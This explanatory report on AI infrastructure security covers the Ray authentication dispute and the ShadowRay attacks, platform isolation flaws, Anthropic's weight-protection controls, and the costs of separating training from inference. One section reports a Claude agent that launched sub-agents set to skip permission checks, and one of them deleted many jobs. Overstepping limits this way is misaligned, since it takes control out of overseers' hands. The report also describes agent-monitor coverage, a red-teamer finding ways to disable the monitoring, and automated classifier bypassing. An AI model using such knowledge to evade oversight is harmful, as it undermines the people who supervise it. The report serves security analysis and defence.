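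An early change to Ray's code added a password for Redis, a database that Ray used internally, but the interfaces for submitting jobs stayed open. In a thread on Ray's forum, *Securing the Ray clusters*, one user described Ray as wide open to anyone who found the cluster and asked whether the project planned to add access control. The reply was that there were no current plans but that feature requests were welcome.

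### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, three groups of security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them but argued that the fifth, the lack of authentication (CVE-2023-48022), was neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that the dashboard's missing password was not a vulnerability, because a vulnerability normally gives attackers some power they did not already have. Under Ray's design, anyone who can send the dashboard a request is already inside the security boundary and may run any code. That boundary is the network around the cluster, which the operator is responsible for securing. Anyscale also worried that users would trust a built-in password too much and neglect the network. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication in a future release as a second layer of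 defense.

Ease of adoption is another argument against requiring a password, though Anyscale did not make it in that statement. Ray became popular partly because a researcher could install it and start a cluster with very little configuration. A password shared by every machine and program would have made Ray more annoying to set up, and it would have done little to protect the many early users who worked alone on private machines.

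Anyscale's argument holds for clusters set up as the documentation advises. Many were not, which Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* (March 2024) attributes partly to the setup materials. Ready-made configurations, including ones in Ray's official guide for Kubernetes (a widely used system for managing containers), made the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections. This does not by itself expose a cluster to the internet, but it leaves the firewall as the only barrier. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) notes that the company's own hosted clusters had authentication switched on.

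The disagreement made the flaw harder to detect and fix. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), still marks it "Disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a company could scan its systems, get a clean result and still have an open cluster. For two years there was also no fixed version to install. The gap in scanning was real, although Oligo has a commercial reason to stress what scanners miss because it sells software that watches running programs for signs of attack.

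### What intruders could reach

Oligo's 2024 report described the first known attacks on AI workloads through a flaw in AI infrastructure, which the company named ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, including some at medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Most of the clusters already contained cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an intruder remote control.

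The intruders could reach much more than computing power. On various clusters Oligo found:

- production AI jobs, which an intruder could have used to steal a model or tamper with it during training
- passwords for production databases
- keys for logging in to other machines, and administrator access to cloud accounts
- access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, some of which allowed the holder to replace a company's published models

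Job histories showed that intruders had copied files of scrambled passwords. For most of the other items, Oligo could show only that an intruder had access. It valued the affected machines at almost a billion dollars, using cloud prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. That figure reflects the cost of renting the hardware and is a poor measure of the victims' losses. The attacks' starting date is also uncertain. Oligo put it in September 2023, before the flaw became public, because an internet address linked to the first miner was already accepting connections then.

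A second campaign, by different attackers, may have begun in September 2024. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that the attackers used each compromised cluster to find others, and often took only about 60 percent of its processors so that the owners would not notice. One cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Elsewhere the attackers took credentials that gave full control of a production database, and they could also see users' requests and the files of privately developed models. The attackers again mainly mined cryptocurrency. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that they could have stolen models, but report no case of it.

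One server in the second campaign was connected to a network drive that held 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, the product of several years' work. Separate Ray clusters for training and inference would not have protected those files if both clusters had mounted the same drive.

### How many clusters were open

Counts of exposed clusters differ widely. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, lists 315 exposed hosts as of March 28, 2024. Oligo had just written of thousands of servers. The two figures may measure different things, because one visible dashboard can control many machines. Some owners may also have closed their dashboards after the publicity.

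Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of exposed servers in November 2025, "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000", based on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They compare this with a few thousand at the time of the first report, but a caption in the same article gives the growth as tenfold, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't estimate how many. They confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The number of open clusters very probably rose after the warnings of 2023 and 2024, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many belonged to real companies.

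Even the low counts weaken the case for leaving isolation to the operator. Anyscale had published its advice, and in March 2024 it released a free tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, but attackers were still finding large unprotected clusters 20 months later.

### Authentication in stages

Anyscale kept its 2023 promise almost exactly two years later. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale, announced a scheme in which every machine and program in a cluster presents the same secret token, and Ray refuses requests without it. Saglam said the feature would be on by default, but it shipped switched off.

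| Date or release | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Anyscale disputes the flaw and promises authentication |
| March 2024 | Anyscale releases a tool that checks for open ports |
| Ray 2.52, November 2025 | Token authentication available, off by default |
| Ray 2.59 | On by default for local clusters, though some can still start without a token |
| Ray 2.61 | On by default for all clusters |

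The documentation for Ray's token authentication gives the dates for the last two steps. As of early December 2026, the newest version of Ray on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 2.60.1. Three years after Anyscale's promise, then, a company that installs Ray on several machines still has to turn on authentication.

The security company VulnCheck objected to the 2025 default and registered it as a new flaw on the day Ray 2.52 came out. The organizations that run the catalogue withdrew the entry within a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, they ruled that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that it conflicted with the 2023 entry. A threat model affects any later testing because it guides testers and determines which of their findings count as flaws. If the threat model excludes attacks from a hostile network, a tester who gets in from one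 has not officially found a flaw.

Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, with no connection from the internet to the cluster, but attackers could still reach it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page, or even an advertisement, could use the developer's browser to run commands through Ray on the same machine. Ray had a safeguard against requests from web pages, but some browsers allowed a page to get around it. Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to update. Token authentication would have stopped the attack even with the faulty safeguard, because the web page could not have read the token.

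Oligo reported in 2024 that Anyscale had postponed authentication because it was complicated and might break existing installations. The development documentation for Ray 2.61 shows roughly what setting it up involves. Operators have to copy an authentication token to every machine and every program that submits jobs. Tools that collect Ray's performance data also need the token, unless the operator exempts them. A cluster's head node won't start without a token, and a machine with the wrong setting can't join. Users who run Ray on top of Spark, another system for distributed computing, must put the token on each Spark machine beforehand. None of these changes is large, but thousands of teams have to make them, and neither Anyscale nor its users have published how much time or money they take.

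Ray had no authentication, and several other companies did similar work to make up for this without waiting for Ray to add it. Google Cloud published advice on hardening Ray from the outside. Red Hat built network isolation and authentication into its OpenShift AI platform and applied them automatically to each new Ray cluster. Anyscale later announced network restrictions, automatic encryption certificates and role-based access for Ray on Kubernetes.

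By contrast, TorchServe, PyTorch's program for serving models, requires a token by default and creates the key file itself, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*. The project is no longer maintained, so it provides little evidence about long-term drawbacks, but it shows that a model-serving tool can have authentication on by default.

The new token controls who can use a Ray cluster but does not separate the jobs within it. All users share the same token, which never expires and which Ray stores unencrypted in a file. An attacker who stole it from an inference job could access the training jobs in the same cluster. Anyscale was right that authentication could not replace isolation, and Saglam still tells operators to restrict network access as tightly as they can.

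### Customers' models as hostile code

Ray's developers left isolation to the operator. Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP were operators that ran models or training jobs for many customers on shared machines. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested whether one customer could reach another's data on these platforms. Its researchers signed up as ordinary customers and submitted their own code as a model or a training job, which all three platforms were built to accept.

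Hugging Face lacked a boundary between a customer's container and the machine it ran on. Through their model, the researchers could take on the machine's identity within the cluster and read secrets that might have given them access to other customers' models and data. They found a second problem in Spaces, the company's service for hosting AI applications. Customers shared an internal store of software images, and poorly limited permissions would have let one customer overwrite another's images. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix both problems before publication.

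Replicate, an inference platform, had a weakness in its internal network. A customer's container could interfere with a connection to the central queue that carried all customers' requests and results. An attacker could have read other customers' prompts or changed the answers they received, without needing anyone's model weights. Wiz reported the problem in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it.

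SAP AI Core, which business customers use to train and run models, had the most extensive problems. SAP restricted the network access of customers' training jobs, but the researchers got past the restriction. The internal services behind it accepted requests from anyone who could reach them, much as Ray does. The researchers used these services to obtain customers' cloud credentials and private AI files, and could have taken full control of the cluster. Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first of them in mid-February, but the researchers used two new flaws to bypass that fix by the end of the month. SAP finished the repairs on May 15.

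In September 2024, Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the host machine. Nvidia's first patch was incomplete, and in July 2025 Wiz published another way to escape a container through the same toolkit. Because so many AI platforms depend on the toolkit, Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers alone to separate customers, and to add a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine.

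These studies show which boundaries had failed, but not how common such failures were. Wiz, which sells cloud security, chose the targets and had no reason to publish a study of a platform where it found nothing. The companies did not disclose what the repairs cost.

### One unsafe pattern in several frameworks

Retrofitting security is harder when other projects have copied the faulty code. In 2024 Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its models, accepted network messages in Pickle, the same risky format that many PyTorch checkpoints use. Anyone able to send such a message could run commands on the inference server. Meta switched to a safer format that October.

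Oligo then found almost the same lines in other inference software and published the results in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. The affected programs included vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used open-source inference engines, as well as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's developers acknowledged in a comment that they had adapted their file from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both engines.

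Meta's fix therefore protected only users of Llama Stack. Each of the other projects had to learn of the problem, write its own fix and persuade its users to install it. Nvidia and Modular patched their software. The vLLM project had moved to a new engine without the flaw and made it the default. When Oligo published its findings, Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched and SGLang's fix was incomplete. Measurements of the cost of late fixes usually track a defect within a single project, so they leave out the repeated work of fixing the same flaw in several projects.

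The messages were meant to pass between parts of one inference system, which is probably why nobody had secured them. This design repeats Ray's assumption on a smaller scale, and the assumption fails if the operator leaves the connection open or an intruder is already on the internal network.

### What designers could have foreseen

A basic threat model of Ray would have put the Jobs API near the top of its list of interfaces, with a note that anyone who could reach it could run code. Ray's developers already knew this, but they underestimated the chance that operators would misconfigure the network. A threat model helps address that risk only if it treats ordinary users' mistakes as threats. The fix at that stage could have been small, such as creating a token automatically and refusing outside connections without one. Ray 2.61 will do something similar, after years in which users built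 clusters, scripts and monitoring around the open default. The change would probably have taken less work at the start, though no one has measured how much less.

The operators of the shared platforms had even less excuse for missing the general problem, because running strangers' code was their business. If their threat model had treated a customer's model as hostile, they would soon have asked about machine identities, shared image stores and internal queues. They probably still would not have found the particular gap in SAP's network restrictions, or the two flaws that defeated the first repair, because finding those took someone inside the system who was trying to get out.

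Outside researchers were also needed to find the browser flaw in Ray, but for a different reason. Ray's developers had foreseen an attack from a web page and built a defense, but it depended on behavior that varied between browsers. Designers working on one inference engine also had no easy way to learn that another project had copied their code, or that thousands of their users had left a port open. Oligo found the copied code by comparing projects and the open ports by scanning the internet, neither of which is possible before the software is in use.

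## Anthropic: limits added to running systems, then a trial of isolation

Ray's maintainers added authentication after attackers had compromised hundreds of clusters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tightened its security without a known theft prompting it, but it was also changing systems that people already depended on. In 2025 it put new limits on the accounts, devices and networks that could be used to reach its model weights. In 2026 it began testing whether its staff could work on networks with no outside connection.

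Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which leaves out details that could help attackers. Public sources give a fairly good account of what the company built but much less information about how well it works and what it cost.

### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic bases a model's protections on what the model can do. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model was that capable, though it had not established that it was. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company applied ASL-3 anyway, partly because it expected to have to debug its first attempt and wanted to start before the protections were essential. One part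 of ASL-3 guards against misuse by customers, and the other protects the model's weights from theft.

The security team began with a threat model of six attack routes. An attacker might get in through an employee's device, a software supplier, an office, or a server or service in the cloud, and would then try to gain wider permissions and steal the weights. Outside partners checked this list, and red teams staged attacks that exposed oversights in the controls. Auditors examined the initial design and suggested important improvements, so testing influenced the design while it was still being developed. Anthropic did not publish how many problems the testers found or how hard they would have been to fix later.

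The company added more than 100 new controls, most of them already used by other security-conscious organizations. Two-party authorization protects the model weights most directly. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account would still need the second person's approval.

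Software allowlisting protects employees' devices by letting them run only programs that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic credits it, together with its monitoring software, with blocking less sophisticated malware. The company also tightened the rules for changing code in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It now requires cryptographic signatures and, for some changes, extra reviews, and it uses Claude to help review routine edits. Anthropic says these rules did not slow engineers down significantly, but it gives no measurement. The only figure it published on the program's resources was for staffing. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that its policy had anticipated. That figure covers all of the company's security work, not just the new controls.

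Anthropic considered its egress limits on the environments that hold weights more experimental. Before engineers can set such a limit, they have to find out what data already leaves, by which connection and why, or they will cut off something people need. In its ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic called the limits a "forcing function" for understanding and governing these data flows, and said the exercise had made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

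That remark is useful evidence about timing. A company that designs its boundaries first can list the permitted flows before anyone relies on them. Anthropic was retrofitting a working system, so it had to discover the flows already in use, and it has not published how long that took. It also planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Exceptions tend to accumulate in retrofits because some existing jobs or teams cannot work under the new rules and get permission to ignore them.

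By February 2026, Anthropic described ten of the controls as notable. Besides those above, its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Another control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the request carries valid credentials, so a stolen login is of little use on the thief's own machine. The list also includes network segmentation, which Anthropic describes only as isolation between environments of different sensitivity, without specifying whether training and inference are separated from each other.

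### How long two terabytes take to leave

The time needed to steal a model over a network is the model's size divided by the rate at which the thief can send data. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte," so 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, serves as an example.

| Total outbound limit | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
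| 32 megabits a second | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

The last column assumes that the thief can store each number in 4 bits instead of 16 and accepts some loss of quality.

A developer can base the limit on how long it expects to take to notice an intruder. If that is 30 days, the limit for a 2-terabyte model is about 6 megabits a second, or 1.5 if the thief compresses the weights first. The limit has to apply to the environment as a whole, because a hundred servers that may each send 10 megabits a second can together send a gigabit, and the theft again takes 4.4 hours.

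An inference environment often cannot set its limit that low. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second and each token takes up 4 bytes as text. The service must send 32 megabits a second just to deliver its answers, and at that rate a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in 5.8 days. Using all of that capacity would leave no room for the answers, and customers would notice. Using a tenth of it would be harder to detect but would take 58 days. The developer can also divide the service into clusters, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. With 20 clusters, each needs to send only 1.6 megabits a second, and a thief confined to one would need about 116 days.

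A training environment does not serve customers. Its routine outbound traffic is mostly logs, measurements and results for researchers, so that traffic can be limited much more tightly than traffic from an inference environment. If a training run spans several sites, the limit has to apply to traffic leaving the group as a whole.

The harder problem is that the finished model must be moved to the inference servers. Under a limit of 10 megabits a second, the legitimate transfer would take 18.5 days, as long as a theft. The developer therefore needs a faster path for approved releases, or has to carry the model across on physical media. A thief would most like to use the faster path, so a second person's approval is most valuable there. Reinforcement learning requires more of these exempt transfers, because the servers that generate rollouts repeatedly need new weights.

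Anthropic expected its limits to become strict enough over time that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. This works only if the attacker can't lift the limits, so designers who worry about attacks by states want hardware to enforce them.

### Insiders and cloud providers

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and state programs that attack widely without singling out a target. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders," which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill.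 RAND's SL3 covers a similar level of outside attacker but includes insiders.

Anthropic added the exclusion to its policy the same month it activated ASL-3, and critics thought the exclusion undermined the rest. If many technical employees can request access, a criminal group can take over one of their accounts, which is a common way to break into a company. Two-party authorization helps only partly. The hijacked account cannot approve its own request, but the attacker might give the approver a convincing reason, particularly if the account's real owner makes similar requests every week.

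Claude runs on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service. In late 2025 a critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy. The company had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic argued that each of the three providers could order such a team to take Claude's weights from machines in its own buildings. With unlimited physical access, the team could probably read the weights from memory. The critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at only about 6 percent, but objected that Anthropic had promised a defense it did not have.

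Anthropic staff replied that the company applies ASL-3 in every cloud where it deploys the models concerned. They also argued that "insider" normally means anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. On this reading, the exclusion covers only the few people at a cloud company who have authorized access to weights. The standard still covers people who can reach the machines but lack that authorization, and the staff believed Anthropic was well protected against them. One employee said they did not know why the policy refers to access to systems when it was meant to refer to access to weights.

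Defenders of the arrangement added that large cloud providers design their systems to keep their own operators out. Amazon's main server design gives its staff no way to read a customer's data, whatever their privileges, and an outside security firm reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with time and physical access have often defeated such protections, and noted that Anthropic's own paper on sealed servers calls for defenses that most data centers did not yet have.

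The critic has the better case on the policy's wording. The policy lists "internal employees" and corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope, and few readers would guess that some people at a rival company might count as insiders. The facts are harder to judge. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including logical separation, protection against insiders, and approval for access to deployed models, but it has not published evidence of how well each partner meets them. No one has shown that a provider's staff could obtain the weights.

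Anthropic later conceded part of the point, writing in February 2026 that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment than it had yet made. According to a security blogger's review of the next edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company expects protection to get harder as it rents computing power from more providers whose security is uneven. Tighter checks on customers will also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because they will leave fewer other ways to get unrestricted use of a model.

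This dispute is about released models, so separating training from inference would not settle it. Separation matters more for models that Anthropic does not release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company does not plan to release an internal model called "Model 2," which appears to be more powerful than its best product.

### A trial of air-gapped work

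In 2026 Anthropic moved away from fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, and began publishing goals with target dates in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to start a few "moonshot" security projects, because the company thought the world's best-resourced attackers might someday target it.

The original candidates, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, included a mock secure research environment. This was to be a very small copy of the company's main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections called "green lines," and equally strict physical security. Anthropic wanted to learn what such an environment would look like and how much it would slow people down. Another candidate would have limited researchers to using models through software interfaces, much as Shah and colleagues propose. A third was to study whether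 the company could do all its model development on confidential computing hardware.

By April, Anthropic had chosen the mock environment and one other project. It promised an inventory of the components it would need, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by May 15. On May 5 it postponed the deadline to September 30 so that it could put the same resources into a broad effort to harden its existing systems, which it expected to bring larger safety benefits. Anthropic also reported that, after its first discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

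Hardening and isolation thus needed the same resources, and hardening came first for the time being. This is sensible if an attack could come next month, but a company with many weaknesses to repair may put off the redesign that would have made some of the repairs unnecessary.

The October 19 update was more hopeful. Anthropic had prototyped its key workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and had examined the systems that would take longest to change before it could operate behind an air gap. It spent most of its effort on prototype environments, where it ran workloads to see how much these environments would reduce productivity. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It did not focus on the physical security in the original plan. The company now intends to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future."

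Anthropic has so far published no figures from the productivity tests, which are the most relevant experiment at a leading developer for estimating the burden of separation. The update also omits the cost and schedule estimates that the first phase was supposed to produce. Anthropic has not explicitly withdrawn the doubts it expressed in May, though its plans suggest that it now considers at least isolated inference feasible.

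Anthropic has not explained why it is isolating inference first, but the reason may be that inference traffic is more uniform. Inference needs the larger outbound flow, but most of that flow is text that can pass through one gateway, and engineers can define in advance what it should contain. Researchers send less data but need many kinds of connection, including public code, outside datasets, and websites for agents to practice on. Each of these needs a replacement before an air gap is possible.

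Anthropic already offers some inference on closed networks. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data. Users need security clearances and must work from accredited networks. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was not monitoring how they used the model. A developer that cannot connect to an environment will generally find it harder to see what its model is doing there, though Anthropic did not give this as the reason.

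The other moonshot project deals with altered or swapped models. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production servers and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. To do so, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare and harmless data integrity fault. Adding the egress limits also taught the company something about its existing system.

Anthropic's remaining hardening goal runs to July 2027. In October, the company added targets for data center physical security and computing platform security because it is building more of its own data centers and renting more machines without a cloud provider's software on them. These new sites are probably its best chance to set boundaries before anyone depends on connections that cross them.

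### Agents that work across the boundary

An air gap gives little protection against an attacker already inside, such as an AI agent with an employee's permissions. Anthropic's employees use Claude agents to write code, produce data and run jobs. Some of these agents run in sandboxes, and the company relies heavily on monitoring for the rest.

In February 2026 another Claude model checked at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filtered and summarized. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test, the monitor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial but subtle attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that most employees approved simple commands automatically, and that those who did review commands had become less careful because nearly everything they saw was harmless.

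By August the company had two monitors. One checked only the model's output, including all output from common types of agent when the model was using extended reasoning. The other also checked the prompts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the second monitor covered 25 percent of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02 percent of everything else. If it picks requests at random, an agent in the 0.2 percent group would make about 350 requests before there was an even chance that one had been checked. Researchers had also increased the number of transcripts they read to about 50 a week.

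The same review describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. Following instructions left over from an earlier arrangement, the agent started other agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the problem when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

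In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Later that month it extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for pre-release models for several weeks while it built a new monitor for them. Most of that training had since resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer version of the monitor. This pause is the nearest thing to a measured disruption in Anthropic's account of these changes, but it resulted from adding monitoring to training that was already under way, not from separating networks.

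METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It accepted the "low" risk rating as its best guess but questioned the method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also highlights this verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards. It was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

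This is a serious concern about relying on monitoring where there is no boundary. If the risk is low because the agents are not yet very capable, it will rise as they improve, unless the controls improve too. A boundary that denies an agent access to a cluster works even if a monitor misses the relevant request.

### Attacks on the infrastructure

In October 2026, Anthropic met its roadmap's goal of "world-class internal red-teaming," which concerns harmful answers from its models, not attacks on its infrastructure. The company built an automated system that searches for ways past the classifiers that block questions about biological weapons. It compared the system with outside participants in its reward program on 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the reward program had taken weeks to months. The result is impressive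 for testing misuse safeguards, but it does not show whether an intruder could reach the weights.

Public results from infrastructure red-teaming are scarcer. Anthropic hires penetration testers and pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems, but it has not published how many flaws they found, or how long repairs took, before and after May 2025. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten notable controls as the February report. Anthropic removed caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying the six, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the egress limits, for example, have a known gap.

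A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the August report. It also acknowledged that simple ways to switch the monitoring off remained, and described them only in the unredacted version. The exercise suggests that a skilled outsider with inside access can find real problems fairly quickly. It cannot show whether Anthropic's other security work made those problems easier to find, because there is no comparable test of an earlier or later version.

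In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public. The key let them send requests to the models but not copy the weights. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

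In October a startup called Cathedral, which sells cybersecurity services to the US government, reported a larger intrusion. Its researchers had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, as well as contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. They did not get source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

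Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day. It then disconnected the affected services until their vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia, which summarizes reporting by The Washington Post. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the reward program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data, in line with industry practice.

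This is the outcome one would hope for when a company keeps its business systems apart from its weights, but it is weak evidence that the boundary works, because neither side has reported that Cathedral's agents tried to cross it. The agents succeeded in hours, whereas people had failed for days, but this speed is also hard to interpret because the agents were attacking different software, which may have been easier to break into.

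Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Stamos considers connecting outside applications to company systems an industry-wide problem, but one that Anthropic could have handled better. Some of the accessible Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Two-party authorization and egress limits protect weights, but an attacker looking for the methods behind the next model might have found something useful in those messages without accessing a training cluster.

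## Reinforcement learning and shared fleets: what separation costs

Anthropic has not published how much productivity it loses to its isolated prototypes. Other developers have described how they run their machines in enough detail to estimate part of that loss. Their accounts also contain the best practical arguments against strictly separating training from inference, which are that separation leaves hardware idle and hinders reinforcement learning.

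### Machines that change jobs at night

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gets far more requests during the day than at night. According to its early 2025 account of its inference system, which Atlas Cloud reposted, the company runs inference on all its nodes at peak hours and moves some to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, the service occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800 GPUs.

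If DeepSeek could not move nodes, it would have to reserve 278 of them for inference around the clock. On average, 51.25 nodes, or 410 GPUs, would sit idle, which is 18 percent of the reserved fleet. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, the idle capacity would cost $19,680 a day, or about $7.2 million a year. This expense would add 23 percent to the daily inference cost of $87,072 that Baptista reported for Reuters.

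This estimate is based on a single day. A fixed fleet would also need spare nodes for busier days, so the real loss could be larger. But a developer can fill some quiet hours with customers' work that never crosses the boundary. DeepSeek already charged developers less at off-peak times.

Counting nodes also misses unused capacity on machines that are nominally busy. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of production traffic against a small model on eight H800s, which used only 18.9 percent of their computing capacity on average. Operators keep this slack because requests come in bursts. In one five-minute stretch of a Microsoft trace, the busiest second had more than four times the average number of requests.

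The ROSE system keeps a customer-facing model and a model in training on the same GPU and gives customers priority. It raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed set of GPUs, while customers' response times stayed within their targets. Part of the gain comes from extra hardware, since ROSE could use 16 to 64 serving GPUs.

In ROSE, training and inference share even individual GPUs. Guo and Tomlinson count container escapes among the risks of sharing hardware. ROSE was designed to protect response times and cope with slow links between clusters, and neither problem involves an attacker. A developer using such a system would rely on the software that divides each GPU to keep customers' prompts separate from unreleased weights.

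### The reinforcement learning loop

Fleet sharing saves money, but a developer could give it up. Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with a strict split because each round of training includes a round of inference:

1. The trainer, a group of machines that updates the model, sends its current weights to a group of inference servers called rollout servers.
2. The rollout servers run the model on a batch of tasks, usually with several attempts at each. If the task is programming, the model issues a command, a sandbox runs it, and the result goes back to the model. This can happen 30 to 50 times in one attempt.
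3. A program, such as a set of unit tests, or another model scores each finished attempt.
4. The trainer compares the scores and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The new weights go to the rollout servers, and the next round begins.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed this loop for an 8-billion-parameter model learning software engineering on 32 GPUs. A successful round took 366 seconds on average. Generating text took 54 percent of that time, updating the weights took 23 percent, and starting the sandboxes took much of the rest. At this pace, the trainer would send out new weights about 236 times a day.

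### A hundred copies a day

A leading developer's model is much larger and its rounds may take longer, so a reasonable example is a 1-terabyte model updated 100 times a day. Copying all 8 trillion bits 100 times a day requires an average of 9.3 gigabits a second.

Suppose the security team limits egress between the trainer and the rollout servers to 10 megabits a second to make theft slow. Copying the model once would then take 9.3 days. The loop needs a new copy every 14 minutes, which requires more than 900 times that bandwidth. Raising the limit to 9.3 gigabits a second would let the loop run, but a thief could then copy the model in 14 minutes too. Carrying drives across by hand is practical for an occasional release, but hardly for transfers this frequent.

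The required speed is also higher than the average, because in the simplest form of the loop both groups of GPUs sit idle while the weights are copied. Finishing each copy in a minute would require about 133 gigabits a second.

The developer can therefore either put the trainer and the rollout servers in the same protected zone and apply the egress limit at that zone's outer edge, or change the training method so that much less data has to move.

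### Splitting the work for speed

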